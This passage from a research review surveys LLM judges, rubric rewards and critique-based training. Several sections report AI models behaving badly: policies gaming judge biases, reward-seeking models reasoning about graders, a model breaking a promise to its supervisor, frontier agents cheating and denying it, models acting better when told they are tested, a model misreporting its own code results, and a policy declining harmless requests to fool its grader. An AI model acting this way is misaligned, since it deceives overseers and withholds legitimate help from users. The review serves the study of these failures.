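$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where *r*<sub>clean</sub> is an ordinary rubric score and *b* is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer. Qwen3.5-27B acted as both judges. Because the researchers recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the policy began to earn the bonus without improving the clean score.

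The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions, with four biases for each task. They counted exploitation as starting once the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
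|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm or reassuring phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Medical | Closing phrases such as "feel free" | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Instructions | Words such as "empower" | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | A three-part structure | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Medical | A particular format | – | Never |
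| Instructions | Warm or blessing phrases | – | Never |

The odds ratio describes whether the feature occurred in good or bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(B \mid T)\,/\,(1 - P(B \mid T))}{P(B \mid \text{not } T)\,/\,(1 - P(B \mid \text{not } T))}$$

where *B* means that the answer has the feature and *T* means that its clean score is above 0.5. If 10% of good answers and 17% of bad ones praise themselves, for example, the ratio is about 0.54.

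Within each task, exploitation tended to begin earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature tends to appear in good answers, training reinforces it along with the qualities that made them good. When a feature tends to appear in bad answers, its effect on the score must first make up for those answers' low clean scores. This resembles the "conditional advantage" that Egashira and colleagues found in arithmetic training.

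The ratio can't be the whole explanation, because two features with similar ratios, 0.91 and 0.86, took 91 and 301 steps. Wang and colleagues think that the policy never exploited the last two biases because it rarely produced those features, and that longer training might have changed this. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) supports the idea that frequency matters. In its math experiments, predicting which flaw a policy would exploit required knowing both how often the judge accepted a pattern and how often the policy wrote it. In 5 of the 12 main runs, the pattern the policy exploited did not rank highest on either measure.

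Once the policy had found a bias, how quickly it exploited it depended on how hard the feature was to write. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to include each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time with words, tone and self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the three-part structure. The structure also spread most slowly in training. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 hardly affected how fast it spread after discovery. A larger bonus led to earlier discovery, but the order of the biases stayed the same.

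The bias toward self-praise did the most harm and took the longest to find, so a short trial run could miss it. On a separate instruction-following test, the policy scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bias and 23.7 after training with this one. On HealthBench, it scored 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1, respectively.

On Arena-Hard, a general test in which an LLM compares answers, the self-praising policy from the instruction task scored 10.5, slightly higher than the 8.5 scored by the policy trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's judge favors answers with some of the same features.

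They also built an agent to find exploitation in training logs. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It detected all six cases, usually within about 20 steps of the measured start. A simpler monitor that checked fixed samples from each run missed three.

### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described a similar pattern, *reward overoptimization*, in 2022, before rubric rewards became common. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarizes their finding that, beyond a certain point, training against a learned reward model lowers the score from a "gold" reward model. The medical policy trained with the weak judge showed the same pattern on HealthBench.

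A developer can limit overoptimization from verdict errors by stopping training when the reference grader's score peaks, but a reference grader that uses the same faulty rubric won't reveal a rubric error. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel's rubric score rose until almost the end of training. The trained policy scored much higher than the untrained policy even on HealthBench's separate rubrics, but judges without a rubric rated its answers to HealthBench questions slightly lower overall (4.41, compared with 4.64 for the untrained policy).

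### Policies that reason about the grader

The policies in these experiments could find a flaw by trial and error, without knowing how the grader worked. A policy that has learned to reason about what the grader rewards could find flaws faster. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint post by OpenAI and Apollo Research, calls a model *reward-seeking* when its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a model in training had to produce a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt revealed that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about this and answered 4.

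Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that reward hacks may have learned to skip difficult software tests out of habit, without reasoning about the grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it predicts that the grader will reward good behavior. The two can therefore be hard to tell apart from their answers alone.

To separate them, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on invented articles and textbooks about its graders. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is

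$$\text{grader gap} = P(\text{style} \mid \text{grader wants it, leadership doesn't}) - P(\text{style} \mid \text{leadership wants it, grader doesn't})$$

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader over the other authority. The comparison needs that other authority because a model shown only the grader's preferences might answer as if users shared them.

The researchers tested checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while gaps between other authorities stayed small. The accompanying paper, Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a test in which the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that graders reward completing the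 task, and 9% of the time after reading that they reward honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit rewards. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A Kimi model with similar training changed much less.

These results suggest a problem for rubric judges, because a reward-seeking policy will try to satisfy the judge's interpretation of a criterion even when the rubric's writer meant something else. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't show how strongly released models seek reward. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

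### Do the newest models cheat less?

The best models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat less on recent tests than models did in mid-2026, but this may be partly because they recognize the tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most denied it when asked. MIRI's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (September 2026) describes agents that reason explicitly about fooling the grader and sometimes ignore instructions not to.

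On December 1, the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios, with five attempts at each variant. In one scenario, an agent has to free up shared storage and can do so by deleting a file that another team is using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The test measures how agents carry out tasks, so a low rate doesn't show that a model would avoid exploiting a rubric judge's errors in training.

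A low rate may also depend on whether the model knows it is being tested. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same statement lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the findings as very tentative, after only a couple of days' work. Fable 5.2 also seemed almost entirely honest on most of peralice's other tasks, until a closer look at some solutions showed that it had misreported the numbers in its own code.

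## Does a judge that writes critiques train a better model than one that only scores?

Experiments so far don't show that a judge trains a better model when it writes a critique before its score. One study found almost no difference, one found that judges that reason first train better models, and one found that judges that score directly do. All three used another language model to grade the trained models. In the two studies that found a clear difference, the better judges worked in the same way as that grader, which may explain much of their advantage.

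### The same judge with and without a critique

Zhang, Li and colleagues ran the most direct test, changing only the judge's instructions. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the more capable gpt-oss-20b. They used about 17,000 medical and 16,000 science questions for training, each with a rubric. For each question, the policy wrote eight answers, the judge decided which criteria each answer met, and GRPO trained the policy using the weighted totals as rewards. GPT-OSS-120B, the reference grader, then scored the trained policies on two medical and two scientific test sets.

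In the standard setup, the judge wrote a critique and then a true-or-false verdict, one criterion at a time. The table shows the results of changing one part of this setup. Two policies, two judges and four test sets make 16 comparisons per row. A gap counts as clear if it is larger than the sum of the two results' standard deviations, which is only a rough test.

| Change to the standard judge | Policy's average score: higher / lower / equal | Clear gaps |
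|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | 10 / 6 / 0 | 4 higher, 1 lower |
| Verdict with no critique | 8 / 7 / 1 | 1 higher, 1 lower |
| Verdict first, critique afterwards | 12 / 2 / 2 | 5 higher, 1 lower |
| All criteria in one call | 6 / 10 / 0 | 0 higher, 6 lower |

Leaving out the critique made almost no difference overall. Of the 16 gaps, 14 were within the normal variation between runs, compared with 10 or 11 for each of the other three changes. The 16 comparisons aren't independent, because each trained policy was evaluated on two of the tests.

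Putting the critique after the verdict looks more promising. This order had the best average in 12 of the 16 settings, including two ties, while critique first and no critique each had the best in three. But all five clear gains came with the smaller judge. The largest was on a science test, where the score rose from 0.302 to 0.346. With gpt-oss-20b, verdict first did better than critique first in four comparisons, worse in two and tied in two.

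The researchers repeated the comparison with a policy and a judge of 7 billion parameters each. Putting the verdict first gave higher scores on three of the four tests, each by less than one point out of 100, but scored 3.5 points lower on the fourth, so putting the critique first gave a slightly higher average.

### When a bad critique misleads the verdict

Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a wrong critique can *anchor* the verdict, meaning that the judge decides in line with its own mistake. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to explain why a first dose is small, and the answer does so in its last paragraph. If the judge misses the explanation and writes "The answer gives no reason", the verdict consistent with that critique is "false". If the judge gives its verdict first, the mistaken critique can't affect it. A more capable judge writes fewer false critiques, so whether the critique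 or the verdict comes first should matter less, as it did for gpt-oss-20b.

Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, leaving out the critique would help as much as moving it to the end. With the smaller judge, giving a verdict and then a critique beat giving only a verdict in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the eighth, even though no critique came before the verdict in either setup. The difference must come from chance or from the wording of the prompts. One prompt asks for a brief justification after the verdict, while the other tells the judge to leave the explanation empty. Asking for a justification may change the verdict.

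The new order had the highest accuracy of the three in five of eight settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. But it also made judges more lenient than critique first did, so they recognized more of the met criteria and also gave credit for more unmet ones. The critique supported the verdict more often in seven of the eight settings, as one would expect when the judge is justifying a decision it has already made.

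The larger judge, gpt-oss-20b, may also have reasoned before every verdict, whatever the prompt asked for, because it normally reasons privately before its visible reply. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) used it as a judge that outputs only a score, and varied how much it reasoned beforehand. Zhang, Li and colleagues report switching this reasoning off in separate experiments without training, but they don't mention doing so for the training judges. If gpt-oss-20b did reason during training, even its "verdict only" version was a form of critique-first scoring, and the comparison is weak evidence about direct scoring. The smaller judge has no separate reasoning stage, so its results are the better test.

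### Finer ratings and batched criteria

Training on ratings from 0 to 10 produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, but in only three of eight with the smaller judge. Ratings reduced the share of tied answers in all eight training settings, which gives group-relative training more differences to learn from. gpt-oss-20b's verdicts were less accurate with ratings in all four of its settings, even though ratings usually produced the better policy. The accuracy figures for the two formats aren't fully comparable, because the measure gives partial credit to a rating close to the right one.

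Part of the gain from ratings may come from the order in which the judge gives its verdict and explanation. The rating prompt printed in the paper lists the score before the explanation, while the standard true-or-false prompt lists the explanation first. If the judges followed the listed order, the comparison changed both the type of verdict and its position.

Fewer tied scores don't guarantee a better model either. When gpt-oss-20b judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without writing a critique, 38.8% of groups of answers had tied scores and so gave no training signal in the first 80 steps of one run, compared with 6.2% when it wrote a critique first. The average test scores hardly differed, at 0.323 and 0.321 on one medical test and 0.262 and 0.261 on the other.

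Checking all criteria in one call saves computation, but separate calls did better wherever that comparison showed a clear difference. The smaller judge was more lenient when given the whole list, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle. In science, this raised the share of Qwen3-1.7B's groups without a training signal from 2.6% to 33.8%.

GPT-OSS-120B graded all these policies, so a general tendency to score too high wouldn't favor any judging format. The comparison would be unfair if training with one format led the policy to write in a style that GPT-OSS-120B scores too high. The study has no human ratings that could rule this out.

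### Reasoning judges whose policies fooled the grader

The most dramatic result in favor of reasoning comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b both to train the judges and to evaluate the policies. They had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, then trained Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce those scores. Direct scorers learned only the score, while reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, then improved through reinforcement learning with a reward that fell with the square of their scoring error.

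Each judge then trained policies for up to 1,200 steps, starting from three models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. gpt-oss-120b graded the trained policies on 1,000 other prompts. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference grader's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | 87.8 | Fall after an early peak |
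| Direct, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fall after an early peak |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Keep rising |
| Reasoning, 4B, without imitation | 85.1 | Fall after an early peak |
| Reasoning, 8B, without imitation | 86.0 | Fall after an early peak |

A judge's agreement with the reference grader on fixed answers did not predict how well training with that judge would go. The direct 14B judge agreed with the reference grader slightly more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, but only the policies trained with the reasoning judge kept earning higher scores from the reference grader. Most policies trained with direct judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge while their scores from the reference grader dropped. Larger direct judges delayed the drop, and a penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent it.

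In training with the reasoning judges, the reference grader's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. The researchers read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge and found that the policy had stopped doing the tasks. It declined harmless requests and added text that led the grader to treat declining as correct. The grader's instructions already included warnings against manipulative answers, and adding more didn't solve the problem.

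The trick also worked on a different judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and below o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the part with harder technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, also by misleading the judge. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did not reach these levels.

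Liu and colleagues then tested what gave the reasoning judges their effect:

- **Imitation.** Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, led to the same decline as direct judges. At 4 billion parameters, this changed agreement by less than one point.
- **Rubrics.** When gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for each prompt, the direct 14B judge agreed with it more closely than any reasoning judge did. Its policies still declined.
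- **Length.** The researchers trained 8B judges on shorter reasoning. A judge that wrote 43 tokens on average led to a worse decline than one that wrote 200, and the best results came from the judge that wrote 982.

The judge therefore had to learn the reference grader's own way of reasoning, and to reason at length, not just to reason before scoring. A likely explanation is that the small judge acquired the grader's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool the judge could also fool the grader. Direct judges had weaknesses that the grader didn't share, so the grader detected when the policy exploited them. The success with GPT-4.1 suggests that some of the grader's weaknesses are common among LLM judges.

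The study shows that reasoning judges can train policies that the reference grader rates highly, but it doesn't show that these policies are better. Policies trained with either kind of judge ended up exploiting it. The direct judge's failure is easier for a developer to manage, because its scores begin to diverge from the reference grader's and the developer can stop training when the reference score peaks. With the reasoning judge, both scores rise, so the developer has to read the answers to notice the problem.

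Some evidence suggests that reasoning judges have a more genuine advantage at the smallest size. With 1.7-billion-parameter judges, the reference grader's scores fell for policies trained with either kind of judge, but policies trained with the reasoning judge reached a higher peak and declined less. Even there, the only measure of quality is the reference grader, which also trained the judges.

### Direct judges ahead on short stories

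In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found the opposite for creative writing. Their reference grader was a Qwen3-32B model trained on pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes, which it did for 79% of new pairs. They used its choices as labels to train smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges learned to name the better story immediately, and others to reason first.

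These judges trained policies through online direct preference optimization (DPO). In each step, the policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the policy learns to favor the winner. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference grader on fixed pairs of human stories more often than the direct judges did. But the direct judges trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings.

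The average gap at the peak was 126 points on the Elo scale, which rates players or models by their wins against one another. With a gap of that size, the higher-rated model would be expected to win about 67% of direct comparisons. The 95% uncertainty interval excludes zero in five of the eight settings, but these intervals don't account for differences between repeated training runs.

More training could also make a reasoning judge a worse source of rewards. An early version of one judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Policies trained with reasoning judges also dropped an average of 130 points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges. In one run with a reasoning judge, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the reference grader's rating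 fell from 803 to 501.

The reference grader is a direct scorer from the same model family, and it supplied the labels for every judge. When a different Qwen3 model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the direct judge's policy in only 42 of 80 cases. The reference grader also gave high ratings despite obvious repetition across stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's policy at its peak had the same opening line.

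Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with reasoning judges did best, but their grader also reasons before scoring. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the grader answers at once, and policies trained with direct judges usually did best. A judge that works like the grader may share more of its mistakes, so both would give high scores to answers that exploit those mistakes. Raychev and colleagues list shared preferences between their grader and the direct judges as a possibility they did not test. Human ratings of the same policies would test it.

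Both studies also varied the training method along with the output format. The direct judges were trained only with supervised learning, while the reasoning judges went through reinforcement learning, so the results can't isolate the effect of the critique.

### Why an accurate judge can teach slowly

A judge can rank answers perfectly and still give the policy little to learn from, because the policy's progress also depends on how far apart the scores are. For example, a judge that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 in the right order has perfect ranking accuracy but barely separates them.

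Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a limit on how fast such a policy can improve. Let *V* be the average variance of the judge's scores for the untrained policy's answers to the same prompt. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

$$C \cdot V^{-1/3}$$

where *C* depends on the size of the gain, the policy's architecture and the training settings. If the scores lie ten times closer together, *V* is 100 times smaller and this minimum time is about 4.6 times longer. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the judge's score.

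To test this, the researchers treated an existing reward model as the true measure of quality and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several substitutes for it. All the scores used the same overall scale. One substitute ranked every pair of answers correctly but had a score variance of only 0.111. Another ranked just 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.630. The perfectly accurate substitute raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first few passes through the data, some substitutes worked better than the true measure, whose variance was 0.256.

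After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of judges. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, when policies trained with less accurate judges stopped improving earlier and sometimes got worse.

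The best judge also depends on the policy being trained. A judge that can only separate answers the policy almost never writes gives nearly equal scores to the answers it does write. In tests with four public reward models, the one that trained the best policy differed between starting models, so no single benchmark ranking could have identified the best reward model for every starting model.

These experiments mostly used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the spread of the scores. GRPO does, so under GRPO a small spread matters mainly when answers tie or when the real differences between them are smaller than the judge's random errors. The results of Zhang, Li and colleagues with gpt-oss-20b are consistent with this, since 0–10 ratings separated more answers and usually trained better policies despite being less accurate.

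### A weaker benchmark score but a better policy

Accuracy can also mislead because the benchmark may test different qualities from the ones the policy needs. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) turns each user request into a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the generated text in Spanish?". A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scores the answer from 0 to 100 on each question. The researchers average 25 scores per question and add the result of a program where one can check the requirement. They train a 7-billion-parameter policy with DPO on the pairs of answers that differ most on at least one question.

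On RewardBench, this judge scored 88.5% in the reasoning category and 71.4% in safety. Skywork, a specially trained direct scorer, scored 98.1% and 93.0%. The table compares the policies trained with each judge, with scores rounded to whole numbers. The Arena-Hard scores are adjusted for answer style and the AlpacaEval scores for answer length.

| Source of training labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
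|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 77 | 78 | 71 | 43 | 36 |
| Skywork | 76 | 82 | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Same 72B judge, no checklist | 75 | 76 | 70 | 44 | 33 |
| 72B judge with checklist | 79 | 84 | 75 | 48 | 37 |

The policy trained with the checklist judge did best on the first three tests, which measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. The policy trained with Skywork did better on the last two, which use more general requests. The checklist probably suited the first three better because it scores the individual requirements they test. Its poor safety result did not matter for these tests, but it would matter for a policy that has to refuse dangerous requests.

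IFEval is particularly useful evidence because programs check whether responses meet its requirements, so a policy can't improve its score by persuading an LLM judge. But the gain on IFEval is small, and the researchers found that scores varied moderately between trained models.

The checklist judge writes no critiques. Using the same model as a judge without a checklist made the policy worse on four of the five tests, so the improvement came from the checklist's more specific questions and the accompanying program checks.

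### Using the judge without training

A judge can also improve answers without changing the policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on 200 medical and 200 science questions. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as policies and gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B as judges, all with reasoning mode switched off.

In *best-of-N selection*, the policy writes several answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest. Picking from four answers raised the reference grader's score by an average of 7.8 points over a single answer, and picking from 40 raised it by 17.2. The judge gave only a number, so these gains needed no critique. But the judge had the rubric that the reference grader used, which a deployed system usually wouldn't have.

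In the second method, the judge reads the rubric and picks one to three general kinds of improvement, such as checking facts. It then writes specific feedback without seeing the rubric, and the policy revises its answer once. Scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

The third method, *beam search*, has the judge score unfinished answers and keep the most promising ones. It was less reliable, raising the small Qwen policy's score on medical questions from 26.4 to as much as 52.3 but lowering Llama's score on science questions from 55.1 without search to between 40.5 and 54.8. The judge has to predict how an unfinished answer will turn out, which is harder than grading a complete one.

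Selection gives the policy fewer chances to exploit the judge, because the policy doesn't learn from the scores. But choosing the best of 40 answers can still favor one the judge overrated.

### What the critiques cost

Reasoning judges can need as much hardware as the policy they train. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs to train a policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge. A full run took about 120 hours, so the judge used roughly 3,840 GPU-hours. Training took about six times as long with judges that compared answers in pairs.

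A developer could instead use that budget for a larger direct judge. The arithmetic a model performs is roughly proportional to its size times the number of tokens it reads and writes. For a prompt and answer totaling 1,000 tokens, the 8B reasoning judge, which writes 982 tokens, does about 13% more arithmetic than the 14B direct judge, which writes one. The two judges therefore do similar amounts of arithmetic, but the reasoning judge is slower in practice because it has to write its tokens one after another.

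Direct scoring can also take a lot of compute. In the checklist study, grading the answers with 25 scores per question took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, while training the policy took about three. Using five scores cut the grading time to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit, though results on FollowBench became less consistent. With seven or eight criteria in a rubric and eight answers per prompt, judging each criterion in a separate call takes about 60 calls per prompt, compared with eight when the judge checks all the criteria at once.

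Whether more reasoning is worth the extra computation may depend on how developers turn verdicts into rewards. *RRC* reports that when rewards came from rankings of answers, policies improved as the judge used more computation. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that operate computers and found that more reasoning improved the weakest judge by a few points but barely helped the strongest. Rerunning the same judge on the same input changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts.

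## What happens when a model learns from the critique text itself?

A critic's errors can also reach the policy through the text of its critiques. The policy reads a critique and revises its answer, and the developer keeps the revision as the final output or as training data. Unlike a score, a critique can show the policy where it went wrong and how to fix it. But a false critique can lead the policy to make a correct answer wrong. Several recent experiments have improved policies by training them on revisions, and most of these experiments used an answer key or another check to filter out bad revisions.

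### The revision loop

The policy answers a prompt, and a critic, which may be the policy itself, critiques the answer. The policy then writes a new answer, given the prompt, its first answer and the critique. The developer usually removes the first answer and the critique, then trains the policy to give the revised answer directly, so it should no longer need the critic after training.

Bai and colleagues used this loop in 2022 for Constitutional AI. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model first recommends an app for it. When asked what was harmful about this answer, the model wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. It then revised its answer to advise against the idea. The researchers repeated the critique and revision several times per prompt, choosing a principle at random each time. Revisions that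 followed a critique were less harmful than revisions written without one.

In Constitutional AI, the request for a critique was worded as if the answer was harmful, and no step checked whether the revision was better. The risk of making a good answer worse was small because the prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers, so few answers were good to begin with. The risk is greater for a policy that is usually right, because more of its answers are good.

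### When revision lowers accuracy

Suppose a critic flags 60% of bad answers and 15% of good ones, and the policy revises every flagged answer. Revision repairs 40% of the flagged bad answers and spoils 30% of the flagged good ones. The change in accuracy is

$$(1-g)\,f_{\text{bad}}\,r \;-\; g\,f_{\text{good}}\,s$$

where *g* is the share of answers that are good at the start, *f*<sub>bad</sub> and *f*<sub>good</sub> are the shares of bad and good answers that the critic flags, *r* is the repair rate and *s* is the rate of spoiling. The table applies this to 1,000 answers from a weaker and a stronger policy.

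| | 80% good at the start | 90% good at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers flagged | 120 of 200 | 60 of 100 |
| Bad answers repaired | 48 | 24 |
| Good answers flagged | 120 of 800 | 135 of 900 |
| Good answers spoiled | 36 | 40.5 |
| Change in accuracy | +1.2 points | −1.65 points |

The same critic helps the weaker policy and harms the stronger one, because it helps only when fewer than 84% of a policy's answers are good. If 90% were good, the critic would help only if it flagged fewer than 9% of the good answers, instead of 15%.

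This critic's *J* is 0.45 (0.85 − 0.40), so if its mistakes were random, group-relative training on its verdicts would still improve the policy on average. Revision isn't guaranteed to do so, because it can turn a good answer into a bad one that the policy hadn't written before. If the rates stayed the same, repeated rounds of revision would move accuracy toward 84% from any starting point. But the bad answers left after each round are probably harder to repair, so the limit would be lower.

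### Do judges' critiques help models revise?

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, introduced JETTS, a benchmark that includes a test of whether judges' critiques improve answers. Six judges, the largest with 70 billion parameters, critiqued answers to math, coding and instruction-following tasks. The answering model could revise its answer up to nine times, and the judge then picked the best version. The researchers divided that version's score by the higher of two baselines, the score of the model's first answer and the score of the judge's pick from ten answers written without critiques. A ratio above 1 means that revising with critiques beat both baselines.

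All six judges had average ratios below 1, from 0.941 to 0.996. A 70-billion-parameter judge scored 0.951, hardly better than its 8-billion-parameter version at 0.941. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was the writer, judges picked the unrevised first answer most often.

The researchers read more than 100 revisions and found two main problems. Some critiques praised a flawed answer because it was easy to follow, which gave the model no signal to correct it. Others criticized a correct answer for minor style issues, and the resulting revisions sometimes made the answer wrong. Judge-guided revision raised scores in the rubric experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues, but those judges had access to the reference grader's rubric.

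These judges date from 2024, and newer critics give more specific advice. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write a rubric for each answer. For each criterion, the model then gives a score from 0 to 5, a reason for the score, a specific suggested edit and a rewritten answer. The researchers used about 1.2 million training examples written by GPT-5 and kept only those for which two other models agreed with the score.

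The 7-billion-parameter version improved 73.2% of answers, left 20.1% at the same quality and made 6.7% of them worse. Without the special training, the same Qwen model improved 69.5% and made 10.8% worse, so training mainly reduced how often the model made answers worse. In tests with a smaller version, reasons and suggestions helped only when used together. The model improved 73.5% of answers with both, about 61% with either one alone and 62.4% when it simply rewrote the answer.

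CriticGen's results don't overturn those of JETTS, because Du and colleagues compare each revision only with the original answer, not with the best of ten fresh attempts. GPT-5, which wrote the training examples, also judged the improvements one criterion at a time, so a revision could count as an improvement while making the answer worse in some other way. The researchers also made sure their data covered every level of quality, so the critic was probably given more flawed answers than a strong policy would write.

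A better way to measure the value of a critique is to compare a revision that uses it with a second attempt made without one. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) makes this comparison for AI agents, using a critic that trains alongside the policy. At the same computing budget, revisions guided by the critic gained more reward than fresh attempts did, and their relative advantage was larger late in training.

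Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the quality of a critique matters in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. A 14-billion-parameter model answered each difficult science question up to 16 times, and a 3.8-billion-parameter model wrote the critiques. The larger model got at least one answer right on 83.8% of questions without critiques and on 90.4% with them. The researchers then reused a single critique for all of a question's answers. When they could find one, they chose a critique that had previously turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The score was then 83.3%, slightly worse than with no critique. This measure hides most of the harm because a question counts as solved if any of its answers is correct.

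On IFEval, the instruction-following test, even these harmful critiques raised the score from 77.8% to 88.0%. Some of the benefit of revision therefore seems to come from making a second attempt, regardless of the critique's content.

### Training a critic on the revisions it leads to

An obvious way to train a critic for this loop is to reward it when the revised answer is correct. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, found that such critics learn to give more helpful advice but remain poor at telling good answers from bad ones. They tried three rewards on grade-school math problems:

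- 1 point if the revised answer is correct
- the change in correctness, which is 1 for a repaired answer, −1 for a spoiled one and 0 otherwise
- 1 point for a repaired answer and 0.2 for a correct answer that stays correct

With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too cautious. The policy spoiled fewer correct answers, but it didn't repair many more wrong ones. With the third, the critic became too aggressive, and the policy repaired more wrong answers but didn't spoil fewer correct ones. In each case, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

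The example above shows why the rewards favor different behavior. Suppose the critic gives an answer a probability *p* of being correct. Under the first two rewards, flagging the answer loses 0.3*p* points on average and gains 0.4(1 − *p*), so the critic should flag it only if *p* is below 57%. Under the third reward, the critic loses only 0.2 points for a spoiled answer, so it should flag the answer whenever *p* is below 87%.

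Rewards based on revisions are also a weak measure of the critic's judgment. In the example, a critic that wrongly flags a correct answer still gets the full first reward 70% of the time, because the policy's revision is correct too. A critic that rightly flags a wrong answer gets nothing 60% of the time, because the policy fails to fix it.

Xi and colleagues train the critic in two stages, without changing the policy that writes and revises the answers. In the first stage, the critic is rewarded only for judging correctly whether the original answer is right. In the second, it is rewarded for the policy's correct revisions, plus 0.2 times the first-stage reward, with a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic.

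The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy after one revision. The figures in parentheses are the critic's accuracy at judging the original answers. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards critics only for the revisions.

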